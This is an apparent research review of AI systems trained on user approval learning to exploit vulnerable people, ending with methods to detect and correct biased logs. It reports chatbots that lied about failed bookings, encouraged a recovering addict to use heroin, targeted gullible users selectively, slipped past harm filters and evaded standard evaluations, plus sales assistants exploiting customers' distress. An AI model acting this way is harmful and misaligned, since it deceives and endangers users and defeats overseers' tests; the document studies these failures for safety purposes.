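In simulations, trained models have learned to exploit vulnerable users, but they learned whom to exploit, not when. A direct test of exploitative timing would train a model on a behavioral log in which the researchers know when users were vulnerable, then record which moments the model chose. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published such an experiment. The closest studies test other parts of the process, such as whether a chatbot can learn to single out susceptible people, or whether a recommender learns something different from hurried choices than from careful ones.

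Researchers first looked for this kind of behavior in recommenders. In a 2021 simulation, Kasirzadeh and Evans found that a recommender could learn to polarize users with early suggestions, which made their later clicks easier to get. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues released an early version of their work on preference shifts the same year. These studies used simple mathematical models of users and looked at lasting changes in what people want, not temporary states. Since then, language models have allowed researchers to simulate users who can hold a conversation.

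### Chatbots that learned whom to mislead

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a chatbot on ratings from simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training. In each round, the chatbot replied to thousands of possible opening situations, and a second language model played the user and rated the replies from 1 to 10. Each reply's score was the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the second model gave to each. If it put 70% on an 8 and 30% on a 6, the reply scored 7.4.

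The highest-scoring sixteenth of the conversations counted as thumbs-up and the lowest-scoring sixteenth as thumbs-down. Training then made the chatbot more likely to give replies like those in the first group and less likely to give replies like those in the second. The retrained chatbot produced the conversations for the next round.

There were four settings:

- In *therapy-talk*, users describe a temptation, such as gambling or drinking, and give high ratings to replies that support it. The chatbot learned to encourage them.
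- In *booking-assistance*, the booking tool always fails, but the user can't see this. The chatbot learned to say it had made the booking, or to talk the user out of wanting one.
- In *action-advice*, users are unsure about doing something risky, such as skipping medication. Those who go ahead have a good experience and rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, so more users went ahead.
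- In *political-questions*, the chatbot learned to agree strongly with the user's politics, however extreme.

The harmful replies appeared within a few rounds of training, even though the method finds new behavior only through random variation in what the chatbot writes. In one therapy-talk conversation, a chef who has given up heroin is anxious about a food critic's visit that evening. The trained chatbot tells him that a small dose is a great idea.

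At first, every simulated user rewarded harmful replies. Williams and colleagues considered this unrealistic for therapy-talk, since many people prefer hard truths about their drinking. They therefore split the users into "gameable" ones, who still rated harmful encouragement highly, and others who preferred sound advice. The chatbot could read a profile of each user that listed traits suggesting the person was gullible or independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behavior in them and to treat everyone else properly.

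For example, a restaurant owner named Mateo has been shouting at his staff and snapping at his wife, and wants to stop. In one version of his profile, he is receptive to feedback about his anger, and the chatbot offers to help him explore its causes. In another, he believes the chatbot's advice is infallible, and the chatbot blames his staff and family and tells him to yell more often. His message and the rest of his profile are the same in both versions.

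Follow-up experiments, in which half of the users were gameable, tested other clues. In one, gameable users liked red and the rest liked blue, and the chatbot learned to exploit the difference faster than it had with the gullible and independent profiles. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the safety-trained model more careful at first. The color result is the most relevant one for behavioral logs because it shows that a proxy feature needs no obvious connection with vulnerability, as long as it accompanies higher ratings.

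Subtler clues worked less well. In one version, the first messages differed only slightly between the groups. In another they were identical, so the chatbot had to learn from the user's next reply. It gave harmful replies in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of the rest. If only 2% of users were gameable, the same rates would mean that 15 gameable users and 196 others in every thousand received harmful replies. Most of those 196 would give bad ratings, so training would probably remove the behavior. A weak clue, such as typing speed, may therefore be enough only when vulnerable moments are fairly common. Late-night fatigue could meet this condition more easily than a rare personality trait.

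### Remedies that failed

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing standard safety examples into every round of training. This had little effect on the harmful behavior, even when the examples made up as much as 75% of the data.

The researchers then used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to veto harmful conversations before the chatbot could learn from them. One version of this filter had a general instruction to look for harm, another had a longer list of principles, and a third graded harm on a five-point scale. In a fourth, the chatbot trained on the vetoed conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced harmful behavior, but no version was clearly the best.

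In therapy-talk, the filter removed most of the problematic conversations, but the chatbot still learned to encourage harm from the borderline ones that got through. In booking-assistance, the filter stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but it found another way to avoid admitting that the tool had failed. When a user wanted a weekend pass for a film festival and worried about reading so many subtitles, the chatbot agreed that they could be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film first. This looks like reasonable advice on its own, so it is harder to detect than a lie.

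Standard tests also mostly failed to detect the change. The team used two tests of sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear, and one test of toxic language. Training on user ratings often left the scores unchanged, even when all the simulated users were gameable. With 2% gameable users, the scores were indistinguishable from the original chatbot's. Adding safety data to the therapy-talk training improved the scores but did not make the chatbot less harmful to its users.

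A test question without a user profile contains no sign that the user is gullible, so a chatbot that exploits only gullible users could pass the test. A system that pressures users only after midnight could also pass if the test questions didn't include the time.

### Why a trait is not a passing state

These experiments tested susceptible people but did not test timing. Gameable users were gameable in every conversation, whereas someone shopping while tired may be susceptible at midnight but not at noon.

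A one-step learner trains on some features and a rating, so training works the same way whether "gullible" describes a user permanently or only for the evening. If the profile included "hasn't slept" and the ratings changed accordingly, the same method would probably find the pattern.

But traits are easier to use than tiredness, because they stay in a user's history, where the chatbot can read them every time, while tiredness leaves faint clues that soon go out of date. The user also started each conversation, so the chatbots couldn't learn to wait for a time when the user was vulnerable. The ratings came immediately, and nobody simulated what the chef thought the next morning, so the experiments only assume that encouraging him was harmful.

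Williams and colleagues also tried training over conversations of up to ten turns, but this was unstable and produced no more harm than training over one or two turns. The action-advice results show a chatbot changing what people do in order to earn better ratings one turn later, but not wearing people down over several days to make them easier to influence.

*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) does include temporarily vulnerable customers, although it involves no training. The researchers had 15 language models act as companies' chat assistants in 540 everyday situations, each with two options. They recorded which option a model recommended when it had no sales goal, then gave it instructions, hidden from the customer, to get the customer to choose the other one. In one example, an airline customer very short of money asks whether to take a $420 refund or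 a $150 voucher. Without a sales goal, the model recommended the refund all 20 times. When instructed to promote the voucher, it cited the customer's tight finances as a reason to take it.

The customers' messages came in matched pairs. In one message the customer felt too anxious to think straight, and in the other the customer was calm. Another pair contrasted customers for whom money was extremely tight "right now" with customers for whom it was not an issue. Two other language models judged whether each reply used the customer's situation as a reason or as pressure to accept. The measure of targeting was

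(increase in exploitative replies to the vulnerable customer) − (increase in such replies to the matched customer)

where each increase compares replies with and without the sales goal. For the nine open-weight models, the result was 6.7 percentage points for anxiety and 10.4 for money trouble. Offering the models points for success raised these figures to 11.6 and 15.8. Across all 15 models, 12 targeted at least one of these two states. The behavior isn't inevitable, since GPT-6.1-sol almost never pushed the company's option, and GPT-5.4-mini used money as a lever less often with poor customers than with comfortable ones.

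This is evidence that many existing models can turn a temporary worry into a sales argument, so a reward for sales wouldn't have to teach them how. But the customers in the study were fictional, announced their states in plain words and chose when to write. Jiang and colleagues therefore tested whether models exploit passing states, but not whether they choose the moment to do it, and didn't measure whether real customers would have given in.

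### Learning from people in a hurry

*Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport and colleagues, 2023), a study of prejudice, comes closest to providing a log of behavior under known conditions. It starts from the idea that people favor their own group more when they choose quickly than when they stop to think, so a model that learns from quick choices may pick up a bias that its users don't want.

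In the first experiment, 981 people chose films to watch. Each film came with a recommendation from a stranger, whose randomly assigned name suggested a race and gender. Some participants had five minutes, heard that this was not much time, and saw a clock counting down in milliseconds. The others had 15 minutes and a slow clock. People with plenty of time were 1.4 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the stranger seemed to belong to their own group. For people in a hurry, the difference was 3.1 points.

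The researchers then trained one ranking model on the hurried choices and another on the unhurried ones, and tested both on the same people, whose choices were in neither model's training data. The model trained on hurried choices ranked recommendations from a person's own group 2.7 places higher than those from other groups, compared with about one place for the model trained on unhurried choices.

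The second experiment, with 753 white men, is harder to interpret. Their preference for their own group was 0.8 points without time pressure and 0.5 points with it, and neither figure was statistically significant. Yet the models ranked own-group recommendations 1.9 places higher after training on unhurried choices and 3.3 places higher after training on hurried ones.

Part of the explanation is that ranking magnifies small differences. Suppose people choose one film 18.5% of the time and another 18% of the time. They treat the films almost equally, but a model that sorts by predicted choices will put the first above the second for everybody. A notification system that always picks the hour with the highest predicted sales magnifies small differences in the same way. But the hurried men did not make more biased choices than the unhurried ones, so their data only weakly support the idea that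 hurry caused the larger gap in the rankings. In a trial registration also titled *Automating Automaticity*, Agan (2025) planned a repeat with 3,200 white men. Half of them would be in a comparison that cuts the hurried condition to one minute. The registry had no results by March 2026.

Agan and colleagues also looked for the effect on Facebook. In a survey of 300 Americans, people said they thought less when scrolling through the News Feed than when looking through People You May Know, the list of suggested friends. The team then watched 662 US users open their News Feeds. Interviewers noted the order of the first 60 posts, and users rated how much they wanted to see each post from a person. Among posts that users wanted equally, those from friends of the user's own race appeared 1.19 places higher. The ratings showed no clear preference for the user's own group.

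The team recorded friend suggestions for 436 users and detected no bias in them. The data rule out an own-group advantage of more than about 0.19 places. A smaller audit of 200 people in India, comparing Hindus and Muslims, found an advantage of 1.11 places in the News Feed. It also found no clear bias in friend suggestions, though this estimate was less precise.

The Facebook results fit the theory, but the two systems differ in much more than how carefully people use them. Users also rated posts by how much they wanted to see them, but suggested friends by how familiar they were. The first film experiment is better evidence because participants were randomly assigned to hurry or not. It shows that a temporary condition can leave a bias in the data that a model then reproduces, which is the label-bias step of exploitative timing. The models only ranked films, so they had no opportunity to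 learn that hurried people were easier to influence, or to seek them out.

### Sales pitches and deception

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested persuasion in general. They trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Unlike AdLlama, which learned from real clicks, these models learned from the responses of 20 audience members simulated by GPT-4o-mini, who compared two versions of each text and explained their choices. The study used two training methods. Rejection fine-tuning taught the models to imitate the more popular version, and text feedback also taught them to predict the audience's explanations.

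El and Zou report that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The first figure means that a trained Llama model beat the untrained one in 56.3% of comparisons, where 50% would be a tie. The second is a relative rise, from 2.28% of pitches to 2.60%, and it comes from the other training method. The full results for sales are:

| Model and training method | Comparisons won against the untrained model | Deceptive pitches before training | Deceptive pitches after training |
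|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, text feedback | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |

If each model wrote one pitch for each of the 1,024 test products, the 14.0% rise is about three extra deceptive pitches, which could easily be chance. Deception also rose more in Qwen, whose sales barely improved after training, than in Llama, whose sales clearly improved. The sales results therefore don't show that the models won customers by deceiving them.

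The social media results are more striking but less consistent. After training with text feedback, the share of posts containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79% for Qwen but fell from 7.78% to 5.53% for Llama, although Llama's posts also became more popular. Across all tasks, El and Zou found more harmful content in nine of ten comparisons, even though they had instructed the models to stay truthful. The models wrote for the audience as a whole and could not single out a tired or worried customer.

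### Flattery in ChatGPT

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 reached real users. According to OpenAI, the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company thinks the thumbs-up reward and the update's other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting this behavior. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

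As in the experiments by Williams and colleagues, the usual tests did not reveal the problem. OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI's launch process included no test for sycophancy, and the company released the model because users had reacted well.

OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. Because the company made several changes at once, we can't tell from the episode how much the thumbs data contributed. OpenAI says the chatbot's memory of past conversations made the flattery worse in some cases, but it has no evidence of a broad effect. It didn't report whether upset users got worse replies than calm ones. The episode makes it plausible that training on approval can make a popular chatbot encourage impulsive behavior, but it doesn't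 show that the chatbot targeted anyone.

### Did the simulated users build in the result?

Critics could say that Williams and colleagues built their result into the experiment. They had a language model play users who reward encouragement to gamble, and training on those rewards produced a chatbot that encouraged gambling. The gameable users were also unusually consistent, giving good ratings only when the chatbot supported the harmful act. Real people are less predictable, which would make any pattern harder to learn. Williams and colleagues accept that parts of their settings are unrealistic and that only experiments in real use could show whether and how often such behavior occurs.

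Because of this objection, these results can't be used to estimate how common the problem is. But the objection applies less to findings that weren't built into the simulation. The researchers decided how users would rate replies, but they didn't decide that a model's safety training would fail within a few rounds, or that the model could pick out 2% of users. They also didn't tell it to discourage bookings once the filter had caught its lies.

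Real users sometimes approve of potentially harmful replies, as the simulated users did. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched conversations with Anthropic's Claude chatbot for ones that could distort a person's beliefs or values, or lead them to act against those values. In data from users who had given feedback, conversations with a moderate or severe risk of this received thumbs-up at an above-average rate. The team also found people who had sent messages Claude wrote for them and then regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". These people may not have been the ones who pressed thumbs-up, and a risky conversation doesn't always do harm.

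Sharma and colleagues also analyzed 1.5 million ordinary conversations and found signs of severe vulnerability in about one in 300. That is a sixth of the smallest share of gameable users that Williams and colleagues tested, so it is unclear whether a model would learn during training to target so small a group. Milder states, such as tiredness, are presumably much more common.

El and Zou checked their simulated customers against real people. Participants compared 925 pairs of product descriptions and preferred the trained Llama model's version 56.2% of the time, close to the 55.9% in the simulation. This suggests that a language model can stand in for the average reader of a product description, though not necessarily for somebody who is exhausted or in distress. The participants also didn't have to buy anything.

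Williams and colleagues note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do something very harmful occurred on some of the few platforms known to train on user feedback, including Chai. This training could have caused the behavior, but companies that train this way may also have had weaker safeguards. Among the five companion apps that replied manipulatively to users' goodbyes, Chai did so at the lowest rate.

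The same objection would apply more strongly to a simulation of exploitative timing. Researchers could give each simulated customer rested and exhausted hours and let the model choose when to send an offer. But they would first have to decide how much exhaustion changes what people buy and how often they regret it, and no study of real shoppers has yet measured those effects.

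## How can contaminated data be detected?

A test for exploitative timing has to show that the timing changed what people chose and that the changed choice was worse for them. A change in choices alone can't distinguish exploitation from convenience. If the shopping app sells twice as many headphones at 11:40 p.m. as at noon, its late customers may be tired, or they may just have more time.

### Randomizing the hour

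A shopping app can test whether the timing of a headphone offer affects sales by randomizing the hour. It first picks the customers who will get the offer, then randomly assigns each of them to receive it at noon or at 11:40 p.m. In a large test, the two groups will have much the same incomes, habits and interest in headphones, so a clear difference in sales must come from the hour. The analyst should count everyone assigned to each hour, including people who never opened the message. People who open a message around midnight are an unusual group, so comparing only them with the noon openers would bring back the differences that randomization removed.

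The analyst should also keep counting purchases for several weeks, because a midnight message may only bring forward a purchase the customer would have made on Saturday. Roth Tran (2022), in *Sellin' in the Rain*, checked for such shifts in the daily sales of a clothing and sporting goods brand. Weather still had lasting effects on sales after she accounted for purchases that moved to other days, other stores or the brand's website.

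In another version of the test, each customer gets offers at both hours, in random order and in different weeks. Each customer is compared only with themselves, so differences between night owls and early risers don't bias the comparison. This works better for snacks or videos than for headphones, since someone who bought a pair in the first week has little use for another in the second.

Ordinary logs can't replace randomization, even if they follow the same person through many hours. On nights when the woman shops at 11:40, something else about her day is probably different too. She may have worked late, or her old headphones may have broken. The logging policy adds another difference if it sends midnight offers only when it predicts she will buy. Researchers can study payday without randomization because employers set the date in advance, but the timing of exhaustion isn't fixed that way.

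Logs can also contain sales that are wrongly attributed to a message. The marketing blog MineThatData (2007) suggests a way to measure this error for catalog companies that use an outside firm to match web orders to mailings. The company mails a catalog to only one of two customer groups but tells the firm that both received it. Any order from the other group that the firm credits to the catalog is a mistake. A shopping app could use the same method to estimate how many of its midnight sales would have happened without a message, though this tests the effect of sending the message, not the effect of the hour.

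The influence of conditions at the time of purchase is easier to interpret when they can't affect what the buyer gets. *Weather and the Psychology of Purchasing Outdoor Movie Tickets* examines advance sales at an outdoor cinema. The weather at the time of purchase strongly influenced customers, even though it was irrelevant to their later visit and they could look up a reliable forecast. This is good evidence that the timing of the purchase changed their choices, but they may still have enjoyed the film.

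### Finding out what people think later

To show that a choice was worse for the person, researchers need a second judgment made in a different state. Bushong (2025), in *Behavioral Economics*, describes an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen in which 200 employees in Amsterdam chose a snack to receive a week later. When the snack was due right after lunch, when people would be full, 26% of those who chose while full picked something unhealthy, compared with 42% of those who chose while hungry. Both groups were choosing for the same future moment, so their hunger when choosing would not affect how much they enjoyed the snack.

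Companies rarely have such a neat comparison, but they do have records of what happened after a sale. A return or refund shows that the customer went to some trouble to undo the purchase. Cancellations give similar evidence for subscriptions and insurance. A complaint can also explain what went wrong, but few people complain. Later surveys can cover purchases that can't be returned, such as a meal or a lost bet. The company should survey noon and midnight buyers after about the same delay and at the same time of day, since their mood at the time may affect their answers.

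These outcomes are most useful in combination with randomized timing. Suppose 1,000 noon offers lead to 40 sales and 2 returns, while 1,000 midnight offers lead to 60 sales and 6 returns. The return rate rises from 5% to 10%. But if 40 of the midnight buyers would also have bought at noon, and they return only 2 of their purchases, the other 4 returns come from the 20 sales added by the midnight timing. The return rate for those added sales is 20%, twice the midnight average.

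Some people order two similar dresses and plan to keep one, so a return is not always a sign of regret. ASU News' *What the items in your shopping cart reveal about the likelihood of returns* (2026) describes research showing that return rates depend partly on whether the items in an order complement or substitute for one another. If night-time shoppers order more substitutes, they will return more for reasons unrelated to tiredness. Analysts should therefore compare orders with similar contents.

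### Coats ordered on cold days

The best model for a test based on delayed outcomes is a study of mail-order clothing by Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang (2007), in *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders*. *Projection bias* means that people know their tastes will change but underestimate by how much. A hungry shopper knows she will be less hungry later, and still buys too much food. Economists usually write this as

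predicted value = (1 − α) × true future value + α × value in the current state

where α is 0 for someone who predicts perfectly and 1 for someone who assumes that the present will last forever.

Suppose a woman will own a coat for 100 days. It is worth $1 to her on an average day and $3 on a freezing one. If she orders on a freezing day, the coat is really worth about $3 + 99 × $1 = $102. But if α is 0.5, she values each later day at $2 and the coat at $3 + 99 × $2 = $201, so she buys it for $150. When it arrives on an average day, it seems worth only $100, and she sends it back.

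Conlin and colleagues looked for this pattern in about two million orders of cold-weather items. When the temperature on the day of the order was 30°F lower, customers were 3.95% more likely to return the item. *Projection Bias in the Car and Housing Markets* (Busse, Pope and colleagues, 2012) gives the same effect as 0.57 percentage points, which implies a rise from about 14.4% to 15.0%, or roughly six more returns per thousand orders. Conlin and colleagues also fitted a model of the bias to their data and estimated α at about 0.5.

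The number of orders alone would have shown very little, because a cold day may remind someone that they have needed a jacket for years, and such a reminder gives them no reason to send the jacket back. Cold spells also tend to last several days, so someone who orders in the cold is more likely to receive the jacket in the cold, when it seems most useful. For a buyer without projection bias, this should make returns slightly less likely.

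The weather on the day the parcel arrives could still distort the comparison. The woman in the example above would keep her coat if it arrived during another freeze. According to a lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare, Conlin and colleagues controlled for the temperature on the day of receipt.

Customers might also have predicted their own tastes correctly but misjudged the weather, expecting a harsh winter because the day was cold. Conlin and colleagues discuss this possibility and cite research in which Brown University students estimated temperatures in Providence fairly well. Busse and colleagues consider errors about the weather hard to separate from errors about one's own tastes. The distinction matters little for exploitative timing, since a seller could profit from either mistake.

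A harder objection is that cold days may attract different customers. If a cold snap brings in people who are only half interested in a coat, they may return more of what they buy, whatever their state of mind. Return rates alone can't rule this out, so researchers would have to compare orders the same people placed on cold and mild days.

No one chose these customers because they were cold, and being cold is a mild vulnerability. The study is useful here because it found a bias in purchase records that contained nothing about how the buyers felt. It used temperature as a proxy for that feeling, and neither the customers nor the company controlled the temperature. No proxy for tiredness varies as freely, although the night when the clocks go forward might work, since many people lose sleep on a known date.

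### Convertibles and snowstorms

Busse and colleagues asked whether the weather also affects much larger purchases. They used more than 40 million transactions from about a fifth of US new-car dealerships between 2001 and 2008, and compared each week's weather with what was normal for that place and time of year. When it was 20°F warmer than normal, the share of convertibles among cars sold rose by 0.22 percentage points from a base of 2.6%. A snowstorm of about ten inches raised the share of four-wheel drives by about 2 points from 33.5%. The researchers then tested several other explanations:

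| Other explanation | What the researchers checked | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers waited for suitable weather to make a planned purchase | Sales over the following 12 weeks | No later drop for convertibles, but a drop that offset about 47% of the snow effect |
| Warm days are better for test drives | Cloud cover, which doesn't prevent a test drive | Fewer convertibles sold in cloudy weeks, at the same temperature and rainfall |
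| Warm days teach buyers what a convertible is like | People trading in a convertible, who already know | A rise of 1.2 points from a base of 25% for 20°F of extra warmth |
| Good weather makes people spend freely | Sales of other expensive cars | No clear change |

These checks are strong evidence that the weather changed what people chose, at least for convertibles. An app's engineers could adapt most of these checks. For example, if late-night offers sell more headphones even to people who already own the same model, the night-time buyers are probably not just learning about the product.

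The snow result also shows that shares can mislead. The number of four-wheel drives sold fell during and after snowstorms, but their share rose because sales of other cars fell further, as people who wanted an ordinary car stayed at home. A shopping app's midnight sales could be misread in the same way. If ordinary shoppers are asleep, impulse purchases may make up a larger share of sales without anyone having become more impulsive.

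The evidence that buyers made mistakes is weaker for cars than for catalog orders. Busse and colleagues found that cars bought in unusual weather tended to return to the market sooner, as trade-ins or used-car sales. But they could see a resale only if it went through a dealership in their sample. Owners also usually lose money when they sell a nearly new car, so someone who regrets buying a convertible may keep it for years. Only 2.37% of all the cars reappeared in the data within a year.

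House sales also separate the moment of choice from the moment of use, because buyers typically move in about two months after signing. Busse and colleagues found that a swimming pool added about $1,600 more to the price if the buyer signed in summer than in winter. Someone who signs in August will probably move in around October, when a pool is less useful.

When someone reverses a decision, the reversal doesn't establish which judgment was right. Health insurance purchases are an example. In *Something in the Air*, Chang, Huang and Wang (2018) found that sales rose by 7.2% on days when air pollution was one standard deviation higher. Buyers were 4.0% more likely to cancel if pollution then fell by one standard deviation during the free cancellation period. They found most support for two explanations, projection bias and salience (smog makes the health risk hard to ignore).

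Health insurance is useful for years, and people may misjudge its value on clear days, although this case looks like the coat study. CUHK Business School's *Does air pollution prompt people to purchase insurance* describes a separate study of nearly 260 Chinese cities, which suggests that households were not necessarily buying too much insurance and that news coverage of pollution had reminded them of a real need. If so, some of the people who canceled when the air cleared were undoing a good decision.

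### How many purchases does a test need?

Differences in return rates are usually small, so tests need many purchases. For two groups with return rates p₁ and p₂, the number of purchases in each group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Telling a 5% return rate from a 6% one takes about 8,150 purchases per group. If 4% of offers lead to a sale, the app must send more than 200,000 offers at each hour to get that many purchases. Detecting the catalog study's smaller difference, 14.4% versus 15.0%, would take about 60,000 orders per group.

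Large platforms can run tests of this size in days, but a small shop may never have enough sales. Larger differences can be detected with far fewer purchases. If returns double from 5% to 10%, about 430 purchases per group are enough.

Surveys can be more efficient than return rates because they measure regret directly. Suppose 25% of noon buyers and 30% of midnight buyers regret their purchase, but only a fifth of them send it back. Return rates are then 5% and 6%, and detecting that difference again takes 8,150 purchases per group. A survey could detect the difference in regret with about 1,250 answers per group. But if fewer than about 15% of buyers reply, a survey needs more purchases than return rates do. The people who reply also may not be typical.

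### Testing the trained model

Engineers can also test a trained model without sending anyone a message. They take a large sample of real inputs, change only the time from noon to 11:40 p.m., and record how each score changes. A higher score at night may only mean that people have more time to shop then. Exploitative timing is a more likely explanation if the later time raises the score of a high-pressure offer but not that of a plain discount on the same product, because extra free time should raise both.

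Offers A and B in the earlier invented example would produce this pattern because only B, which had a countdown clock, sold better in vulnerable hours. The engineers could then check whether returns are also higher in the hours when the model favors B.

The test can fail if other inputs carry the same information as the hour. A model may still detect a sleepless customer from slow typing and a last visit at 3 a.m., so changing the hour alone may barely affect the score. Engineers can change these inputs together, but they should stick to combinations that occur in real life, because the model's scores are unreliable for combinations missing from its training data.

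A test that changes the hour would find nothing in a reward model that reads only the text of an ad, but the model's scores may still reflect the hours when its training ads ran. Engineers can look for this by sending two versions of an ad at random hours and comparing the sales with the model's ranking. In the invented example, the old log made B look better than A, but A would sell more in this test. A model that still ranked B higher would have learned the effect of the old timetable.

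Testers can vary the signs of distress in messages to a chatbot. For example, they might send the same question about a loan twice, adding in one version that the user hasn't slept and can't think straight. Jiang, Li and colleagues tested sales assistants with matched messages like these. A different reply to the distressed user isn't necessarily bad, because a good assistant might suggest waiting until morning, so testers have to judge whether the reply uses the distress to push the loan. The test messages need to contain the signs that a model might exploit, because general benchmarks mostly missed the targeted harm in experiments by Williams and colleagues.

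For a policy that picks its own sending times, engineers can compare those times with the hours when people are reachable:

concentration = share of messages sent in certain hours ÷ share of reachable time in those hours

A value of 1 means that the policy sends messages in proportion to people's availability. If 60% of B's messages go out in hours that make up 20% of customers' reachable time, the value is 3. If those hours are in the evening, when customers mostly have their phones in hand, and make up half of their reachable time, the value is only 1.2. The result depends heavily on how engineers define "reachable". They could use the hours when people open the app without a prompt, but months of late notifications may have created the habit of opening it late. Someone who is reachable at 3 a.m. may be awake because they are distressed, so a policy with a value of 1 can still reach people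 at bad moments.

### The cost of knowing how people feel

Most of these tests use the hour as a stand-in for tiredness or distress, which makes the effect look smaller than it is. Suppose noon buyers are all rested and 30% of midnight buyers are tired. If rested people return 5% of their purchases and tired people return 8.3%, the midnight average is 6%. Detecting the difference between noon and midnight again takes about 8,150 purchases per group. If the company knew who was tired, it could detect the difference between tired and rested buyers with fewer than 900 purchases per group.

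To check whether its offers reach people in distress, a company would have to ask customers how they feel or collect sensitive data such as their sleep records. But a company that can detect distress has most of what it would need to time offers to exploit distressed customers. It could instead study volunteers who agree to share their sleep or mood data for a limited time, and keep that data away from the teams that train its sales models. The volunteers might differ from other customers, though, and people in serious distress may be the least likely to sign up.

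Even with better data on people's states, some regret would go unrecorded. There is no return to log when someone regrets a lost bet or a night spent watching videos until 3 a.m. Even when a refund is available, a person who is exhausted or depressed may not have the energy to send the product back. If so, return rates would understate the harm most for the people whom exploitative timing affects most. A low return rate for midnight purchases is therefore weak evidence that customers are happy with what they bought, unless a survey also finds that they are.

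## Can reweighting or relabelling the logs correct the signal?

Reweighting the records in a log can remove sampling bias if the company knows how its old system timed each message. Label bias is harder to remove, because the company has to find out which purchases people regretted, and most customers never say. Engineers can also delete suspect records, but the model then has to extrapolate to the situations those records came from.

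### Inverse propensity weighting

*Inverse propensity weighting* uses the log of one policy to estimate how another would have done. A record counts for more if the old policy rarely took that action in that situation, and for less if it often did. *Recommendations as Treatments* (2016) proposed the approach for training and testing recommenders. Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, write the estimate as the average, over all records, of

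(probability that the new policy takes the recorded action ÷ propensity) × recorded reward

Suppose the shopping app's engineers want to know how offer B would sell if they spread it evenly over the day. In 10,000 hours, the old system sent B in 30% of the vulnerable hours and 5% of the calm ones. The even policy would send the same number of messages, using 10% of each. A message in a vulnerable hour therefore gets a weight of 0.10 ÷ 0.30 = 1/3, and one in a calm hour gets 0.10 ÷ 0.05 = 2. The log's 60 vulnerable-hour sales and 8 calm-hour sales become

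60 × 1/3 + 8 × 2 = 36 sales per 1,000 messages

instead of 68. Offer A sells 40, so a model that can't see the hour now correctly prefers A. If the old system recorded its propensities, the engineers don't even need to know who was tired.

Reweighting removes the sampling bias but not the label bias, because it doesn't change the sales rate within vulnerable hours. The weights shrink the 60 sales and the 540 ignored messages by the same factor, so B still makes 100 sales per 1,000 messages in those hours. A policy that takes the customer's state, or a good proxy for it, as an input will still send B at those moments.

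Engineers could use the hour to calculate the weights and then hide it from the model. When the model was trained on the unweighted log, hiding the hour made it send B all day. With the weights, it would send A all day, which is best for the customers. But if B sold more than 120 per 1,000 in vulnerable hours, it would outsell A on an even schedule too, and the model would send B to everyone. Engineers also can't hide the hour from a system whose job is to choose it.

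Engineers also have to decide which policy the reweighted logs should represent. *Debiasing Sequential Recommendation with Time-aware Inverse Propensity Scoring* (2026) describes an ideal in which every item has an equal chance of being shown. The equivalent for timing is less obvious, since a schedule spread evenly over 24 hours would give a lot of weight to hours when people are asleep.

### Missing propensities and rare actions

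A company can record its propensities when it sends each message. Yuan and colleagues list recording them correctly as a requirement for evaluating LinkedIn's notification policies. Dudík and colleagues note that companies often know their past policies well, but that engineering constraints make perfect knowledge rare. If the propensities weren't recorded, engineers have to estimate them, and *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020) called evaluating such estimates in complex settings an open problem.

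Errors in the estimated propensities can reverse a ranking. If the engineers put B's propensity in vulnerable hours at 20% instead of 30%, B's sales in those hours get a weight of 1/2, its estimate rises to 46, and it again seems better than A. This kind of error is likely when the old system used information that the log doesn't contain.

Reweighting can't correct for an action the old policy never took in some situation, because the log has no record to weight. Once the app sends only B in vulnerable hours and only A in calm ones, its new log has no vulnerable-hour sales for A. Weighting then estimates that sending A all day would produce 0.8 × 40 = 32 sales instead of 40. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020) prove in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* that the error equals the reward the new policy would have earned from the untried actions, so collecting more data of the same kind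 doesn't reduce it.

The estimate becomes unstable when the old policy took an action very rarely. Suppose it had sent B in only one calm hour in 1,000. Each of those messages gets a weight of 0.10 ÷ 0.001 = 100, and 10,000 hours of log contain about eight of them. Most likely none leads to a sale, and B's estimate is 16 sales too low. If one does, it counts as 100 sales, and the estimate is 84 too high. Engineers can cap the weights, which steadies the estimate but brings back some of the bias.

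The problem is much worse for a policy that makes a series of decisions, because the weights multiply. Suppose the old system decided by coin toss every four hours whether to send a notification. It would make 42 decisions in a week, and the chance that all of them match those of a particular new policy is about one in 4 trillion. Engineers can avoid this by correcting for only the latest decision, but then they miss the effects of the new policy's earlier messages, such as lost sleep.

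Yuan and colleagues compared three weighting methods in a simulation of LinkedIn's notification queue. Weighting whole sequences of decisions gave the lowest bias and the highest variance, while correcting only the latest decision gave the highest bias and the lowest variance. They preferred a compromise that groups similar situations and weights them by how often each policy would reach them. The choice matters because training on a log doesn't guarantee an improvement. They trained 128 policies on the same simulated data with different settings, and only 38 did better than the policy that produced the data.

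### Doubly robust estimation

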